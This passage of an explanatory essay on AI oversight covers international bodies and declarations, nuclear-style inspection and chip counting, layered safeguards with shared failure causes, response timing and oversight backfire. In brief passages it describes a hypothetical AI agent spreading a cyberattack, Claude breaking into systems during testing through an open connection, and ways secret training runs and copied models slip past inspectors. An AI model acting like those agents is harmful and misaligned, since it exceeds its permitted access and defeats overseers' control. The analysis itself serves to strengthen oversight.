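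Governments could fill part of this gap with international bodies, which vary greatly in how much they ask of states.

| Function | What the body would do | What states have to accept | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Weigh the evidence on what AI can do and how it fails | Very little | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Standard-setter | Agree on tests, definitions of incidents and danger thresholds | Pressure to change their own rules | A network of government testing institutes, with no power to bind anyone |
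| Inspector | Check on site that states and companies do what they have promised | Foreigners in their data centres | Nothing |

The UN has made the most progress on the first function. The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments that took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A panel can settle some factual disputes, which helps governments that have no experts of their own, but it can't make anyone act on its findings.

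The network of testing institutes has concentrated on shared research and methods. According to its mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, members plan to develop common practices for testing advanced AI, which may include joint tests. If two institutes test a model in the same way, a third country can use their results instead of repeating the tests.

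In September 2026, a group of governments called for more oversight of frontier AI, including mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and shared reporting of serious incidents. The text, available in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a danger threshold. By 22 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had joined, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States and China had not joined, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

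The next day, experts and company leaders addressed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed building systems that let states verify what frontier models can do.

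On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories that develop frontier models committed to being able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, which many release rules don't cover. The commitment can't cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not.

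Statements with more signatories have tended to contain weaker demands. The United States and China joined 86 countries and two international organisations in calling for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI after a summit in New Delhi, but the statement contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the EU was trying again for a global pact, hoping that Trump's midterm losses had made one more likely. The newsletter also covers an open letter urging the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed, but none of these plans has yet produced any inspectors.

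### How nuclear inspectors work

People who want an inspector for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, states without such weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and the agency checks the declarations. Plants record the material that arrives and leaves. Inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

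They then compare the books with the stock. If B is the amount at the start of a period, R is what the plant received or produced, S is what it shipped or lost, and E is what inspectors measure at the end, the material unaccounted for is

B + R − S − E.

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so it would want an explanation but would not assume that someone had taken the plutonium to make one. Large plants are harder to check. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate only to 1%, the error could be 80 kilograms, about ten times the amount needed for a bomb.

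Accounting of this kind can show that declared material is missing, but not that a state has a second, secret supply. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors normally went only to agreed points in declared facilities. They discovered the scale of the programme in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

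In 1997 the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can choose to sign. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which are hard to remove. In 2003, when the protocol was not yet in force in Iran, the country renovated a workshop before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

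The protocol made cheating harder but still depends on each country's consent. Iran began applying it voluntarily in late 2003, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response.

### What an AI inspector could count

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, because few companies can make them, they have serial numbers, and training a large model takes many of them for a long time. SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 2.9 million days to do that many, so 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. The chips and their cooling might draw 40 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice.

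An inspector could therefore compare chip sales with the chips in declared data centres, and electricity bills with declared use. The open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power. But with chips five times as fast, the same job would need only 6,000, and better training methods reduce the number further, so a secret project becomes easier to hide each year. Some chips are also missing from the records. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports the panel's accusation that China obtains restricted chips through sophisticated smuggling networks.

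Counting chips also doesn't reveal what they are used for. The same data centre can forecast the weather in the morning and train a model to attack banks in the afternoon. To tell the difference, inspectors would need tamper-proof records of the work, or access to the developer's code and staff. Companies would resist, because a leak could cost them far more than a power station would lose if its uranium holdings were leaked. A developer could also remove most of the evidence of a secret training run by deleting it, whereas Iran could not remove every particle of uranium from its workshop.

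A finished model is harder still to control. Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because the store is left with less, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who arrives afterwards would find nothing missing. The copy is also easy to carry. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, which at half a byte each, a common level of compression, would take up about 1.5 terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a phone.

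An AI inspectorate would work best at verifying a limited promise, such as a pledge by states and companies not to train models above a certain size without outside tests. It could do little about smaller models or about how people use existing ones.

The comparison with the IAEA also has a political weakness, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. If an AI treaty treated the leading AI powers the same way, inspectors would miss most of the companies that build frontier models.

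The nuclear treaty also offered states help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections. Access to advanced chips could similarly persuade countries that cannot make their own to accept AI inspections. It would be a weaker incentive for the United States, which already has the best chips, or for China, which is trying to replace them.

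## How much protection several safeguards give together

Every safeguard described so far misses some harms. Supporters of oversight reply that no safeguard has to be perfect, because one can catch what another misses.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared the defences of a hospital or power plant to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hazard usually hurts someone only when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes by people in direct contact with the patient or machine, such as a nurse accepting a wrong triage rating. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as judging a hospital's triage tool by its average accuracy. Reason called these "latent conditions" and thought organisations could find and fix them before an accident.

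Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists "defence in depth", the use of several overlapping protections, among its core safety principles. Google DeepMind also uses this approach to prevent misuse of its models.

### Multiplying the misses

Suppose a hospital has three safeguards, any one of which can stop a harm alone. Each misses 20% of harms. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of harms. Out of 1,000 harms, eight get through, compared with 200 with only one safeguard.

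Now suppose that each safeguard still misses 200 harms in 1,000, but half of those misses have a shared cause that defeats all three.

- The shared cause hides the same 100 harms from every safeguard.
- Of the other 900 harms, each safeguard misses 100, or one in nine, independently of the others.
- All three therefore miss 900 × (1/9)³ of these, which is about 1.2.

The total is about 101 harms, or 10.1%. In general, if each of n safeguards has a miss rate of m, and a shared cause hides a share c of all harms from every one of them, together they miss

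c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but c stays the same.

| Share of each safeguard's misses due to the shared cause | Harms missed by three safeguards | Harms missed by ten safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| One tenth | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Half | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

When half the misses have a shared cause, adding seven more safeguards of the same kind stops almost no additional harms. Adding one safeguard that misses half of all harms, but independently of the others, would cut the share of harms that every safeguard misses from 10.1% to 5.1%. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that a technique for making AI models safe that fails more often can be worth more if it fails in different circumstances.

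Most safety professionals seem to prefer repairing safeguards to adding more. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people who said they knew Reason's model well. When asked how the model suggested making health care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole (fixing a weakness in a safeguard) and 32% chose adding a slice (another safeguard). Perneger counted both answers as correct, but plugging the holes is usually better if they have a shared cause.

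Multiplying miss rates also works only if each safeguard can stop the harm alone. The White House accord provides for four layers, but the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee protect people mainly by getting someone to fix the first layer, the controls. If all five steps from a fault to a remedy must succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, a safeguard works only 77% of the time. A miss rate of 20% is therefore not especially pessimistic.

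Reason's model describes accidents, in which the holes in the safeguards line up by chance, but an attacker can keep trying until they do. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of getting past all three safeguards, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What overseers have in common

Several safeguards against AI harms could easily fail for the same reason.

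| Shared cause | What it can defeat | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| The company supplies all the information | Auditors, regulators and incident databases | Whistleblowers and complaints from people the system harmed |
| Everyone relies on the same tests | The developer's own review, government testing and audits | Samples of real use |
| The same few experts do the work | Audits, expert panels and expert evidence in court | Specialists from other fields, such as aviation safety |
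| One government puts pressure on its agencies | That government's regulators and testing institutes | Independent courts and foreign regulators |

Robodebt shows how one cause can defeat several overseers. Cabinet and the Ombudsman might each have stopped the scheme, but both relied on officials who kept important facts from them.

A less obvious problem is that these safeguards draw on a small pool of experts. METR carried out the study of four developers and the longer one of Anthropic, and two of its staff helped investigate OpenAI's agents. One of those two also sits on the European Commission's Scientific Panel. A danger that METR's staff tend to overlook could go unnoticed in all four places, even though they may be some of the best people for the work.

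It's hard to measure how often oversight bodies fail together, but researchers have measured this for AI models, which developers increasingly use to check one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

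Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the gap doesn't measure unfair rejections. But an applicant whom one model misjudges will have more trouble finding a firm whose model disagrees than if the models ranked applicants independently.

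Using a different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of automated grader, language models and decision models. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one decision model made with confidence. Similar training could explain this, but so could unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human graders.

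### Acting before the harm is permanent

A safeguard can prevent a lasting harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose a biased hiring tool wrongly rejects ten qualified women a week. A yearly audit finds the bias after 12 months, the employer and the vendor argue for two months, and replacing the tool takes another month. By then the tool has rejected about 650 women. If each job is filled within six weeks, the employer can reconsider only the last 60 or so, but the audit still protects everyone who applies afterwards.

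Now suppose an AI agent starts a cyberattack from one computer, and the number of computers it controls doubles every ten minutes. It controls 64 after an hour, 4,096 after two hours and about 262,000 after three. Responding an hour sooner reduces the damage by a factor of 64, whereas an hour makes almost no difference with the hiring tool. Real attacks can spread much faster. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which used no AI, infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

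New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports can't stop such an attack, though a report may help prevent the next one. If the hospital's three safeguards were an automatic block, an auditor and a regulator, only the block could act in time. The miss rate for this kind of harm would be 20%, even if the three safeguards were fully independent.

Manheim and Homewood note that a car's fuel injection works too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers build fixed limits into it. They also warn that feedback can delay the detection of errors, as in predictive policing. If software sends more police to one district, they record more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. An employer has a similar problem because it sees how well the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed.

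### When approval leads to more harm

Some critics argue that oversight can increase harm because an approved system attracts more users or makes them less careful. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to widen the use of AI and count this as a benefit. Whether wider use is a benefit depends on how much safer the system becomes and what it replaces.

Suppose a triage tool handles 1,000 patients a month and wrongly sends home 1% of them, or ten people. An audit leads the developer to halve the error rate. Other hospitals then adopt the approved tool, and its use triples to 3,000 patients a month. The tool now wrongly sends home 15 people a month, although each patient is safer than before. Total harm rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the risk per use falls, which in this case means whenever use more than doubles.

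But nurses previously assessed the extra 2,000 patients, and nurses make mistakes too. If they wrongly sent home 1% of those patients, the number wrongly sent home among all 3,000 fell from 30 before the audit to 15 after it. Five of the avoided errors were among the tool's original patients, and the other ten were among the patients it took over from nurses. Wider use does harm only if the nurses' error rate was below the tool's new rate of 0.5%. Because the audit also made the original patients safer, it leaves patients as a group worse off only if the nurses' rate was below 0.25%.

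This comparison can be harder when the system does something people didn't do before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that better object detection reduces misclassifications but also improves surveillance, which creates more opportunities for harm.

The other worry is that safeguards lead people to take less care. According to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that car safety rules led to more aggressive driving, which offset some of their benefit. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later found that American seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers took more risks. In AI, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a sensible way to save time, but it fails when the tests leave something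 out.

Direct evidence that approval makes people trust AI more is mixed. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mostly expected labels to help, though some doubted that they could rely on one. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some learned that an agency had certified the adviser, others that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences, and others got no assurance. The assurances had almost no effect on trust. People tended to invest more with the mathematically verified adviser, but the difference was not established statistically. Learning whether the investment had succeeded affected trust much more.

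The experiment used imaginary money and measured trust and investment rather than harm. It gives little support to the idea that a certificate makes the public reckless, but we can't infer from it how a hospital's purchasing committee would respond to one. Human review may be more reassuring than a certificate. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they know a person is involved in the decision. That trust is misplaced if the reviewer has one minute per case.

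A weak safety rule for one company can also lead another to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer provides six points of safety and the second company adds four, for a total of ten. A new law then requires the second company's product to reach nine. The developer can cut its contribution to three and leave the second company to add six, so the law lowers the product's safety from ten to nine. In the model, well-chosen minimums for both companies prevent this and can improve both safety and performance. The result is theoretical, but it is a good reason to regulate developers as well as the hospitals and employers that use their systems.

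Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make the more radical argument that if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and failures get worse as systems become more powerful, then a measure that postpones the first failure may do harm. They compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk lets her climb higher first, which makes the fall worse. They exempt ordinary precautions such as maintenance checklists, which don't make aircraft more dangerous over time.

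The argument that precautions make things worse depends heavily on failure being certain and on precautions only postponing it. Oversight that limits how powerful a system becomes would also limit the damage if it failed, as would rules that restrict its access to other systems. Small failures can also teach developers how to prevent larger ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every such measure depends on fallible people and equipment. This is a good reason to doubt promises of perfect safety, but it doesn't show that precautions usually make things worse.

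Auditors can reduce false reassurance by stating clearly what their approval covers and when it expires, as Brundage and colleagues propose. An approval of the triage tool might exclude breathing trouble and expire with the next software update. But busy staff may not read the exclusions, and the participants in Tausch and colleagues' experiment barely responded to different levels of assurance. The hospital would be safer if the tool refused to rate any patient with breathing trouble.

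### The cost of waiting

Oversight can also do harm by delaying a useful system. In the MASAI trial, for every 1,000 cancers, breast screening with AI found 67 more than standard screening. If that holds elsewhere, a health service that waits a year to adopt AI misses those cancers at that year's screening. But health services know this only because researchers spent years testing the system on real patients.

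Researchers have estimated the harm done by slow approval of medicines. After 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration charged drug companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the earlier delay had therefore been harmful and avoidable, and extra staff reduced it without abolishing the review. A well-funded AI regulator could likewise be faster than a poorly funded one.

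AI oversight is too new for a similar estimate, but there are figures for the cost of paperwork and checks. In 2021 the European Commission expected its proposed rules to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The estimate doesn't include the benefits people lose while they wait for a system, or the systems small companies decide not to build. Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to cost more as the level of assurance rises, so it makes little sense to demand as much scrutiny of a text adventure game as of a triage tool.

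### Measures that work without an overseer

Some measures protect people even when every overseer misses a fault, such as building systems that are less likely to cause harm. One proposal, Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai judge that it would avoid several weaknesses that common training methods share, though their analysis is theoretical. It would probably be less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future, so they doubt that private companies would build it, but they think a publicly funded project might.

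A deployer can also limit what a system is allowed to do. Utah's acne AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, even if it misreads a photograph. A separate firewall that blocked all outgoing traffic could have prevented Claude's break-ins during testing, even though nobody had noticed the open connection. But such limits make a system less useful (an agent that can't send email can't answer customers' emails), so companies will be tempted to relax them.

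Making decisions reversible gives overseers more time to act before harm becomes permanent. A bank can hold unusually large payments for a day, and a welfare agency can wait for an appeal before collecting a debt. But holding payments also makes honest customers wait for their money.

Insurance pays some of the cost of the harms that remain, and an insurer can charge careless companies more. Audits could help set those prices, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether. Failures with a shared cause are also harder for insurers to plan for. If 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, an insurer can plan for about ten claims. If they all use the same model, it may get no claims for years and then 1,000 at once.

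For some purposes, the best choice is not to use AI. Manheim and Homewood accept that no existing form of supervision is good enough for certain uses. This is most likely when a harm would be fast and permanent, and limits tight enough to prevent it would make the system useless. The alternative to AI may also have a high error rate, as nurses' triage does, so it needs the same scrutiny. But doing without automation isn't always expensive. The Australian government would have avoided Robodebt's heavy losses if officials had kept checking suspicious welfare files by hand.
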